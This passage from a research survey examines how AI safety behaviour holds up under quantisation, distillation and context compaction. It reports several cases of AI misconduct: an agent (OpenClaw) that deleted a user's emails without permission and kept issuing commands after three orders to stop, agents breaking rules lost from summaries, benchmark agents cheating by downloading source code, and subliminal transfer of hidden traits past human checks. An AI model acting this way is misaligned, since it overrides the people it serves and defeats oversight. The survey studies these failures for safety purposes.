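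Kadadekar also cites Q-realign, which combines realignment with quantisation. A combined procedure can choose settings such as the grid's step size to both preserve outputs and restore safe behaviour, so it avoids a separate round of training afterwards. Kadadekar tested neither repair and recommends checking any such method with direct safety tests.

### Patching selected weights afterwards

Chen and colleagues designed Q-resafe to repair a model that someone has already quantised. It works as follows:

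1. Give the original and quantised models the same prompts. Treat the original's answer as preferred and the quantised model's answer as rejected.
2. Score each weight by multiplying it by the rate at which the model's loss changes with that weight, and ignore the sign. Select the highest-scoring 60% of weights.
3. Train a correction to the selected weights that makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. Repeat the scoring from time to time, because the important weights change during training.
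4. Round the correction to the low-precision format and add it to the quantised weights.

For each pair of answers, the training minimises this loss:

L = −log σ(β log [Q(y₊)/Q₀(y₊)] − β log [Q(y₋)/Q₀(y₋)])

Q and Q₀ are the probabilities that the patched and unpatched models assign to an answer. The preferred answer is y₊ and the rejected one is y₋. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. Before training, Q and Q₀ are equal, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and the patch doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the rejected one, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

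With harmless chat data, the patched 4-bit Llama answered 1.8% of harmful requests, compared with 17% to 42% for the three fine-tuned copies. Patching took 1.2 hours of processor time, while ordinary preference training took 3.8 to 9.6 hours to achieve similar safety. The patch was less effective at 2 bits, where the model answered 12.4% of harmful requests, and with training data that included harmful examples, where the 4-bit model answered 13.5%.

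Chen and colleagues updated only some of the weights in order to protect the model's usefulness. Their own comparison suggests that this was unnecessary:

| Weights updated | Harmful requests answered | Processor hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |

Usefulness was highest when training updated every weight, so updating only selected weights saved time but didn't help preserve anything the test measured. Repair also seems to depend on more than a small group of weights. Updating 20% of them here was not enough to restore safe behaviour, although Wei, Huang and colleagues destroyed it by removing about 3% of a model's weights.

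The patched copy's MT-Bench score of 7.1 is also higher than the original's 6.65, so training must have done more than undo the damage. Safety and usefulness scores don't show what else changed. Counting the answers that flipped relative to the original would give a better idea.

For AWQ, Chen and colleagues used a simpler repair that needed no training. They kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and quantised the rest to 4. The copy's average on the harder tests fell from 36.4% to 25.0%, almost the same as the original's 24.6%. But if this version also protected 60% of the weights, the usual setting, the model would average 11.2 bits per weight and lose most of the memory savings from quantisation.

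Both models in these experiments had about 7 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for much larger ones. The usefulness tests don't show whether a patched model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, which would be an easy way to improve a refusal score.

Q-resafe also needs the original model to supply the preferred answers, and an agent that had overwritten itself would no longer have that model. Chen and colleagues suggest using another well-aligned model instead, but the agent would then learn that model's dispositions, which might differ from the ones it had lost.

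## What a distilled model inherits and what it loses

A quantised or pruned copy of a model starts with the original's weights, but a distilled student learns only from its teacher's outputs on a set of prompts. On other prompts, the student's behaviour depends largely on the weights it had before distillation.

### The loss function

A typical procedure, which Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) follow in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, works like this:

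1. Take a prompt x and a reference answer y from a dataset.
2. Run the teacher and the student on the same text, and record the probability that each gives to every possible next token.
3. Calculate the loss, which is high when the student gives the reference answer a low probability or disagrees with the teacher.
4. Change the student's weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeat with another prompt.

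If p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's, the loss is

L = (1 − α) × [−log q(y | x)] + α × KL(p‖q)

where α sets how much the teacher counts. Budathoki and colleagues set it to 0.5.

Suppose the prompt asks an agent to free up disk space. The teacher gives the next word a probability of 0.7 for "ask", 0.2 for "delete" and 0.1 for "wait", while the student gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the reference answer begins with "ask", the first part of the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The second part, the KL divergence, is 0.10. Weighting the two parts equally gives a total loss of about 0.40. Lowering the loss makes the student more likely to ask and less likely to delete.

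Developers often have only the teacher's text, because many companies don't release their models' probabilities. The student then learns to predict answers sampled from the teacher. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) show that the average loss is then a constant plus KL(p‖q), so with unlimited samples, the best student is the same as one trained on the teacher's probabilities. But each sample contains only one word at each position, so the student must see many answers to learn that "delete" should have a probability of 0.2.

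In a different approach, the teacher corrects the student's own outputs. The student writes an answer, the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. This helps the student handle errors that the teacher would rarely make, and that would therefore seldom appear in the teacher's own answers. For example, if the student has already written "I deleted the folder", it can learn from the teacher how to continue, perhaps by telling the user and restoring a backup. The drawback is that the student has to keep writing new answers throughout training.

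### Behaviour on other prompts

All three approaches compare the student with the teacher only on the training prompts. If every prompt is about cooking, two students could both copy the teacher's recipes perfectly, even if one would refuse to write malware and the other would write it. Both would have the same loss, so minimizing it would not favor either student.

Whether a student model has a behavior after distillation usually depends on its starting point. A student that starts from random weights has no habit of refusing requests for malware, while one that already refuses them may keep doing so, although training on recipes could disturb the habit.

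A small student may also be unable to match the teacher on every training prompt. It will then match the teacher best on common prompts, so the teacher's careful answer to a rare emergency could be in the dataset and still have almost no influence on the student.

### Refusals weakened by harmless tasks

Budathoki and colleagues used about 15,000 ordinary instructions to distill three small chat models, each from a larger model in the same family. Each small model, or student, had already learned to refuse harmful requests before distillation. The researchers trained some students on plain text and others with a chat template, which uses special markers to show a model where the user's message ends and its reply begins. They then tested every student with the chat template. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each student answered.

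| Student | SORRY-Bench: before | Plain text | Chat | HarmBench: before | Plain text | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

Students trained with the chat template refused less than the plain-text students in every case, but they also learned more. Their scores for overlap with reference answers rose from 20–22 to 29–30, while the plain-text students reached 24 or 25. One explanation is that training in one format carries over only partly to another, so the plain-text students showed less of both the benefit and the damage when tested.

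Budathoki and colleagues gave the teacher and student different templates to find out whose mattered. They conclude that the student's template causes most of the damage, but in their results, a match between the two seems to matter more. On HarmBench, the LLaMA student answered 39.8% of requests when both models used the chat template and 29.8% when both used plain text. When only one model used the chat template, the student answered 11.4% or 13.4%, depending on which one did, about the same as before distillation. Gemma's large loss on SORRY-Bench also appeared only when both used the chat template. A mismatch might make the teacher's probabilities less useful, so the student changes less.

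The teacher may not have caused much of the damage. When the researchers fine-tuned the students on the same instructions with the chat template but without a teacher, Qwen answered 31.9% of HarmBench requests and Gemma 53.2% of those in SORRY-Bench, slightly more than after distillation. LLaMA did worse with a teacher, answering 39.8% of HarmBench requests compared with 22.5% without one. Ji and colleagues found in their work on elasticity that further training of any kind tends to weaken habits learned late in training, which could explain most of these losses.

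### Refusals weakened by training on refusals

Adding refusals to the training data can fail as a remedy. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three students on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) in ten languages. They then tested the students on other jailbreaks, some in languages missing from the training data.

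Gemma-2-2B gave unsafe answers to 5.0% of the test prompts before training and 21.6% afterwards. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, an increase within the variation between training runs. The teacher's rate was 3.1%.

Zhang and colleagues partly blame the loss of refusals on the teacher's more nuanced responses. A language model classified a third of them as "boundary" cases, such as a discussion of a sensitive historical event or a careful reply to an unsafe role-play. A small student might learn to engage with such topics without learning where the teacher would have stopped. Removing these cases reduced the loss and sometimes reversed it. The training also lowered all three students' scores on GSM8K's math problems by 5 to 8 percentage points, and removing the boundary cases did not prevent this.

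Distillation can also improve a model's decisions while making its explanations worse. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether a question about social groups requires recognising a real difference between them. The researchers gave the teacher model the correct judgement for each training case, and it wrote a short explanation for the student to imitate. Distillation raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 39% to about 68%, but some of its explanations became more harmful. In one example, the original model wrongly denied that a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholic candidates for a religious post. The distilled model correctly allowed the preference, but justified it by claiming that Catholics have superior moral understanding.

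Pan and colleagues compared explanations before and after distillation, had the teacher write safer versions of those that had worsened, and trained the student on these. The number of worsened explanations fell by 73%, with no loss of accuracy. But the repair used cases from the test set, so the improvement was measured partly on questions already used to train the student.

### Subliminal learning

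Subliminal learning, which gave a model its liking for pandas in an earlier section, passes on traits that have no visible connection with the training data. Cloud and colleagues, who reported the effect, found that it can transmit misaligned behaviour as well as harmless preferences. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated part of their work in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Their experiment had five steps:

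1. Tell a copy of a language model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal.
2. Have it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains something other than numbers in the right format, and sample 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a second copy of the same model, the student, on these sequences without telling it about the animal.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

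Training on numbers might change a model's favourite animal for reasons unrelated to the teacher's preference. The researchers therefore trained a control student on sequences from a teacher that had no instruction about animals, and compared the two students.

The main result also held with Qwen2.5-7B, and the effect was even stronger for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that had been told to love Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the panda teacher's sequences from the control teacher's, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

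The effect was inconsistent, though. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. Gemma-3-4B showed a weaker effect overall, and Ministral-8B showed almost none. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did. For nearly every animal, single-digit numbers carried more of the signal than three-digit ones, although the researchers had expected them to carry less because they leave less room for it.

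Only about half of the Qwen students' replies about animals were valid answers, compared with 99% for the control, and many of the invalid replies revealed the teacher's persona in another form. The students were also less likely than the control to refuse to state a preference about politicians, so training on numbers had weakened a form of caution that the teacher's instruction never mentioned.

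### How numbers carry a preference

Researchers have tried to explain why a student model trained on a teacher's number sequences can pick up the teacher's favourite animal. Zur and colleagues suggested that certain number tokens are entangled with certain animals, so that raising the probability of one raises the probability of the other. But Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect persists when students train only on tokens that are not entangled. They traced it to a few positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. This finding shows where the signal is, but doesn't explain why learning it changes the student's favourite animal.

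Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a set of numbers that someone adds to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. They argue that an instruction to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding such a vector:

v(teacher) = average of [activity with the instruction − activity with a neutral one]

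The vector makes "cat" a more likely answer and slightly shifts the probabilities of numbers. A student with the same weights can reproduce those shifts by learning to add a similar vector, which also makes it more likely to answer "cat".

To test this, Blank and colleagues removed the vector from teachers that still had the instruction. Students trained on the resulting numbers acquired almost none of the preference. Students did acquire it when the researchers added the vector to a teacher without any instruction. In students that had already learned a preference, undoing the change along the learned vector removed more than half of the effect. The vector seems to account for most, though perhaps not all, of the transmission. Across 16 animals, the preferences whose vectors most changed the original model's answers also tended to transfer best (a correlation of 0.75).

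The mechanism explains why teacher and student usually have to come from the same model. A different model represents cats and numbers differently, so the change that best reproduces the numbers may have nothing to do with cats. When Blank and colleagues added the vectors from OLMo to OLMo, it became worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the same instruction. But according to Hu and colleagues, Draganov and colleagues found transfer between different models when the training prompts covered a wide range of topics.

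Whether a distilled model inherits preferences also depends on how it is trained. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, preferences transferred when training adjusted a small set of added weights, but not when it changed all the weights. Transfer also failed with plain gradient descent, in which a few very large adjustments drowned out the small, consistent signal.

Training data can carry a teacher's preference even when the student doesn't acquire it. Hu and colleagues searched for the instruction that best predicted a set of number sequences. They optimised a prompt made of internal vectors, asked the model to put it into words, and kept the most predictive wording. In 18 of 20 trials with Qwen, this wording named the teacher's favourite animal. The method also worked on some datasets that had not changed the student's preference. When the researchers then trained only the student's embeddings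 (the vectors that stand for individual tokens), or added meaningless tokens to its instructions, students that had seemed resistant acquired the preference. Ministral's apparent resistance might therefore disappear under a different training method.

The student may also acquire a trait that only resembles the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers with a preference for one of 30 colours, animals or cities, then measured how much the probability of all 30 answers had changed:

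transfer from z to z′ = average of log [probability of z′ after training / probability of z′ before]

In 678 of 900 cases, the student's probability of giving some other answer rose by a larger factor than its probability of giving the teacher's preferred one. A teacher that liked emerald, for example, made its student favour "green" more strongly than "emerald" by this measure. Random transmission would produce this result in about 870 cases, so the students did tend to pick up the teacher's preference, but not reliably. If the same is true of values, an agent that tried to pass on respect for consent might produce a successor that is polite but doesn't respect consent.

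An agent that trains a successor from a copy of its own weights automatically meets the shared-weights condition. A preference it had only because of a temporary instruction could then last in the successor, even if every training example looked harmless. The evidence comes from small models and deliberately implanted preferences, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in practice.

### Quantising a student with a hidden preference

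Compression after distillation can change how strongly such a trait appears. In Masud and Shefa's panda experiment, one 4-bit method (HQQ) strengthened the hidden preference and another (NF4) weakened it. At 8 bits, the preference stayed close to its original strength. Anyone who tested the model only before quantisation could therefore have underestimated or overestimated the preference in the version people would use.

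Masud and Shefa checked whether HQQ had simply made the model more confident in all its answers. Its answers about animals became less varied, but the change was three to four times as large in the panda students as in the controls. Random noise of the same overall size as HQQ's errors lowered the preference by 1 to 22 percentage points. This is further evidence that the arrangement of the errors matters as well as their size.

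The internal direction that training had installed did not predict the result. It kept about 90% of its alignment with the original direction and more than 93% of its strength after either HQQ quantisation or random noise, although the two treatments shifted the answers in opposite ways. The preference also depended on weights that training had not changed. Quantising only the output layer to 3 bits lowered the students' panda probability from about 55% to about 42%, while the untrained model's stayed at about 17%.

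The greater stability of preferences learned from text about pandas may have more to do with the size of the training change than with its source. Students that learned from text reached the same preference in 9 training steps, while those that learned from numbers took 342. Masud and Shefa acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. The experiment is too narrow to predict what quantisation does to values, but it does give a reason to test compressed models directly.

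### Leaving unwanted abilities behind

It can sometimes be useful for a student not to inherit an ability from its teacher. Unlearning often only hides an ability, as in the models described earlier whose "forgotten" knowledge returned after quantisation. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show that distilling a model into a new network can remove such an ability more thoroughly.

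Researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an otherwise identical "oracle" model on English alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs on both languages. One started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students came to match the oracle almost perfectly, so a test of their outputs would have found no important difference. But when the researchers trained both students on Korean, the one that started from bilingual weights improved much faster. The one that started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the researchers wanted to remove the ability to multiply and divide.

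Developers don't normally have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues also used teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Their procedure, Unlearn-and-Distill, trains a randomly initialised student on such a teacher's outputs. The student relearned the unwanted ability far more slowly than the teacher, and in some tests almost as slowly as a model that had never had it. However, a teacher that still shows some of the ability will pass it on to the student.

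Training a new network from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the teacher's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × random noise

This α sets the amount of damage and is unrelated to the α in the distillation loss. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and has a small random number added to it. More damage makes the hidden ability harder to recover but requires more training to restore everything else. At its strongest setting, UNDO made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining took.

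The results were weaker in a more realistic test, in which Lee and colleagues removed knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma-2-2B. UNDO again slowed relearning, but the model's score on the MMLU exam was on average 4.9% lower. They suspect that the distillation was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original model's training.

Distillation into a new network doesn't distinguish between good and bad traits. The student doesn't learn a weapons ability if the teacher never shows it, and it would fail to learn a good habit for the same reason. If a teacher would stop work when it noticed a gas leak, but no training prompt mentioned one, a student that started from random weights would have no chance to learn that response.

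### Iterated distillation and amplification

The researcher Paul Christiano has proposed iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme for building very capable AI systems through repeated distillation. It is meant for tasks too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge. It depends on each new system being as well aligned with people's wishes as the one before.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In the amplification step, a person H answers a hard question with the help of several copies of an agent. To decide whether a hospital should buy a scanner, for example, H might ask one copy about running costs and another about the number of patients who would benefit, then weigh up their answers. In the distillation step, a new agent learns to give the combined answer directly. The process then repeats with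 the new agent as H's assistant. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical post on the scheme, writes this as

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

where A[n] is the agent after n rounds. In practice, Christiano and colleagues also train a model to predict how H would split up questions and combine answers, so that H doesn't have to take part every time.

The method was tested on five small computing problems, such as finding the shortest distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The agents learned almost as quickly as agents trained directly on the correct answers, and needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while direct training needed tens of millions of answers. These results show that the loop can be stable and efficient, but not whether distillation preserves values, because a program that finds distances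 has none to lose.

Christiano argues that the scheme is safe because each new agent learns from a team made up of a person, H, and several agents. This team is only modestly more capable than one agent alone, but it is stronger than the new agent. H sets the standard for a good answer by deciding how to combine the agents' work, so the new agent learns its goal along with its abilities and has no simple external score to exploit. Christiano also expects some errors to be correctable. If an agent is corrigible, meaning that it helps people find and fix its faults, a slightly flawed copy might still help people correct it.

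The main objection is that no round guarantees any of this. The discussion of *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* says the process could be a random walk, in which each step meets an imperfect local standard but nothing ensures that the end point is good. Christiano offered money for objections, and *Prize for probable problems* lists the winners. The largest award listed, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for arguments about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. An agent that sees only a small subquestion may be unable to tell whether its answer will help people or mislead them. Eric Langlois won another award for giving a reason to think it will be hard to combine easily fooled agents into a system that is much harder to fool.

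The distillation experiments weaken the case that alignment survives by default. Budathoki and colleagues' student models lost refusals that their training prompts did not elicit. Christiano and colleagues anticipated something like this. They require a set of questions broad enough to cover every subquestion the system will ask, and they note that the choice of questions determines how the agent uses its limited capacity. But broad coverage may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues' students got worse at resisting jailbreaks after training on thousands of responses to jailbreaks.

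Subliminal learning makes it harder for the person, H, to act as a check. In the scheme, the agent keeps training on answers that its own copies helped to produce, so teacher and student share their weights. A hidden preference could therefore pass through answers that look harmless to H. H's contribution might dilute the signal, but these experiments did not measure by how much.

None of the experiments tested the scheme itself. Each involved a single distillation, usually into a small student, and no person combined the answers. A designer who used the scheme would also have to choose each new agent's starting weights. Starting from the previous agent's weights may preserve good habits that the questions never exercise, along with any hidden traits. Starting from random weights would probably remove both. Partly damaging the previous agent's weights, as UNDO does, would be a compromise,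 but Lee and colleagues measured only how well this removes unwanted abilities and preserves useful ones, so its effect on good habits is unknown.

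## What happens to an agent's rules when its context is summarised

Compaction, unlike quantisation, pruning and distillation, does not change a model's weights, so an agent can lose a rule to compaction and keep all its abilities.

### From trigger to resumed work

The software that runs an agent decides when to compact. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual sequence, which they studied in the open-source coding agent OpenCode:

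1. After each of the model's turns, the software counts the tokens in the context. It starts compaction when the count reaches a threshold, typically 90% to 95% of what the model can take in.
2. It prompts a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far.
3. It discards the old conversation and starts a new context with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue.
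4. The agent takes its next step using only this new context.

OpenCode's prompt asks for information that would help continue the work, such as what the agent has done, which files it is changing and what comes next. It also asks for any user requests, constraints or preferences that should persist.

The software puts the system prompt back every time the context is summarised, so a rule written there survives, but one that a user typed into the conversation survives only if the model includes it in the summary.

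### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts that Willison (2026) reproduced. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began clearing out messages without asking. A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop three times in the next three minutes while it went on issuing commands. She had to run to the computer hosting the agent to stop it.

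Reports differ on what the agent deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails, The Daily Star reports that the agent trashed and archived hundreds, and Gizmodo reports that it deleted the entire inbox. Gizmodo's version fits the screenshot poorly, because the agent's note on one of its commands excludes recent messages and anything on a "keep list".

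Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Confirming this would require the summary. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she also wrote that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files but might have missed something. A lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after three new orders to stop.

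Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, staged a similar situation 100 times. They asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. The agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did afterwards in 30 sessions. The summary kept the instruction to wait in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%), and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%).

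The comparison before and after compaction is imperfect because the agent received the "continue" message only afterwards. The difference between 8% and 37% is better evidence that the missing instruction mattered.

In another version, the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Restoring a lost rule may not be enough if the summary has also changed the goal. One of the summaries left out the instruction and described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

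### Whether the rule survives the summary

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often compaction leads agents to break rules. Each test gave the agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then a long series of harmless tasks, and finally a request it could carry out only by breaking the rule. A program checked whether the agent's final command broke the rule, for example by including an outside email address.

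Chen ran 1,323 episodes, testing seven models on nine rules, three times per rule in each of seven conditions. Ordinary compaction was the condition in 189 of them. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each model broke the rule or, when the rule wasn't stated, did what it would have forbidden.

| Model | No rule stated | Rule in full context | Rule stated, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
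| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

The rule lowered the overall rate from 47% to zero, and compaction raised it again to 30%, undoing nearly two thirds of the rule's effect. DeepSeek did worse after compaction (16 of 27 episodes) than with no rule (10 of 27), though the difference could be due to chance. Chen suggests that DeepSeek's summaries made the forbidden request look like a normal part of the work.

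A language model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. Across 405 summaries from five of the models, the agents never broke a rule that had survived, but they broke 38% of those that had not. This total includes tests in which someone deliberately tried to get the rule removed. Three other judge models then rescored a smaller set of 81 compaction episodes, and their majority verdicts gave a similar result: no violations in 18 episodes where the rule survived, and 40% in the 63 where it did not. (One of the three judges called every rule missing, so the result rests on the other two.)

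After compaction, the agents broke company policies much more often than safety norms. Five of the nine rules were arbitrary company policies, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English, and the agents broke these in 50% of episodes. The other four were safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, and the agents broke these in only 6%. Training had probably already taught the models the safety norms but not the company policies, so only the safety norms remained in the weights when the text disappeared.

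Where the rule was stated also mattered. In a test with three models and the five company policies, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output.

Models can also overlook a rule because the context is long, so Chen tested this separately with GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule when it was in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. When the model received a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero. This is strong evidence that the missing text caused the violations. However, 5,900 tokens is short for an agent's context, so the test doesn't show that models would still notice the rule in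 a context 20 times as long.

### Swapping the summariser

GLM-5.1 had no violations after compaction, either because it follows rules unusually well or because it writes unusually good summaries. To distinguish these explanations, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the percentage of violations, with 15 episodes in each cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
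|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM broke the rules about half the time when it worked from another model's summary, so its good record came mainly from its own summaries. But the agent also made a difference. With the same DeepSeek summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules in 93% of episodes and Claude in 33%. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent.

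However, when Chen used the summarising component of LangMem, a widely available software library, GLM broke the rules in 14 of 20 episodes. A model that preserves rules under one summarising procedure may therefore drop them under another.

As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Keeping only the most recent messages led to violations in 38% of episodes, while a method that also kept the oldest message led to none. That method worked because the rule was in the oldest message, so it would not protect a rule that the user added halfway through.

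Chen set tight limits on the length of the summaries and ended every episode with a request to do something forbidden, so the overall figure of 30% is not an estimate of how often deployed agents break rules. In ordinary use, an agent might lose a rule and never encounter a situation where it applied.

### Task scores that miss the loss

Salle and colleagues studied compaction in longer, more realistic tasks. Their agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt existing programs from scratch and trained small language models. The researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, so some agents compacted many times and others hardly at all.

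Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can each take in about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can take in about as many, compacted too rarely to provide useful evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers at the higher thresholds but only 0.38 at the lowest. Its scores on rebuilding programs did not change much.

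The program-building task had three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The user stated them only once, in the first message. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, and the tenth left out an average of 1.93. A rule missing from one summary is unlikely to return in the next, because the model writes the next summary from a context that no longer contains the rule.

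Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. This difference may explain part of the rise from 0.92 to 1.93, because most of the later summaries come from the GPT models, which dropped more rules from the start. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted 15 and 28 times per run, while Claude compacted about five times.

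A language model counted the missing rules, and one of the researchers checked 110 summaries without seeing the model's results. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model had marked a rule as present and the researcher had marked it as missing, so the model's count of missing rules was probably slightly too low.

Some agents broke the rules, for example by downloading the original program's source code. But the cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't have started it. The cheating may even have caused rules to be dropped, because a model that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include it in a summary. The study doesn't show whether the missing rules made the cheating last longer.

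Salle and colleagues think that scores stayed stable because the agents could recover most of what they needed from their files. After compaction, an agent can open its half-finished program and see what it has built, but it can't learn from the code that the user banned internet access. A developer who compared compaction methods by task score would therefore have little reason to choose one that preserved the rules.

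### Why estimates of survival range from 17% to 81%

Wang and colleagues found that 17% of constraints survived compaction on average, while Salle and colleagues found that 81% survived in real coding sessions. The gap comes from differences in the constraints, the conversations and the models that wrote the summaries.

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints and put one at a time into the first user message of a context about 100,000 tokens long. The rest of the context usually had nothing to do with the constraint. For the chat version, they built each context by joining about 128 separate conversations. They also included simple compression methods that had little chance of succeeding, such as keeping only the last five messages. GPT-5.4-mini, the one proprietary model they tested, kept between 6.7% and 98% of the constraints, depending on the setting.

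Further experiments showed which conditions help a constraint to survive:

- **Length.** In contexts of 10,000 tokens instead of 100,000, the survival rate reached about 90% in the best case.
- **Position.** Most of the language models were more likely to keep a constraint that came near the end, closer to the request for a summary.
- **Wording.** Adding "This is an important constraint:" raised gpt-oss-120b's survival rate from 9% to 22% with one summarising prompt, and from 24% to 38% with another.
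- **Repetition.** Stating the constraint several times helped, but the benefit levelled off at about 30 repetitions.

Salle and colleagues studied 44 sessions in which people worked with the coding agent Claude Code. One language model found 269 constraints that still applied when compaction began, and another judged whether the next summary stated or clearly implied each one. Users may have stated these constraints at any point before compaction, including just before it. With a different judge model, the survival rate was lower, at 75.5%.

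More than a third of the 269 constraints described something to build, such as a warning message in an app. Since the agent needed these to continue, the summaries lost only 6% of them. But they lost 36% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between stages, and 37% of limits on what the agent could change. The 81% survival rate therefore falls to about 64% for rules about the agent's conduct.

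Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. Artificial constraints therefore explain only part of the low average. The quality of the summariser and the position of the constraint probably explain most of the remaining gap, between 28.6% and about 64%, but neither study varied these in a way that would separate their effects.

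### Repeated summaries

Long-running agents often summarise text that they have already summarised. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, tested this on 20 sets of instructions that developers had written for their agents and published on GitHub. They used Claude Code's compaction command with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and halved the text's length in each round. The model was prompted to keep every safety rule word for word, but only 53% of the safety rules remained after one round and 10% after five.

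If each round had kept a random 53% of the remaining rules, only 4% would have been left after five. Rules that survived the first round were therefore more likely to survive later ones, perhaps because they were short or prominent. Some of the loss was probably unavoidable, because five halvings leave about 3% of the original text, and rules made up 12% of the items in a larger sample of such instructions.

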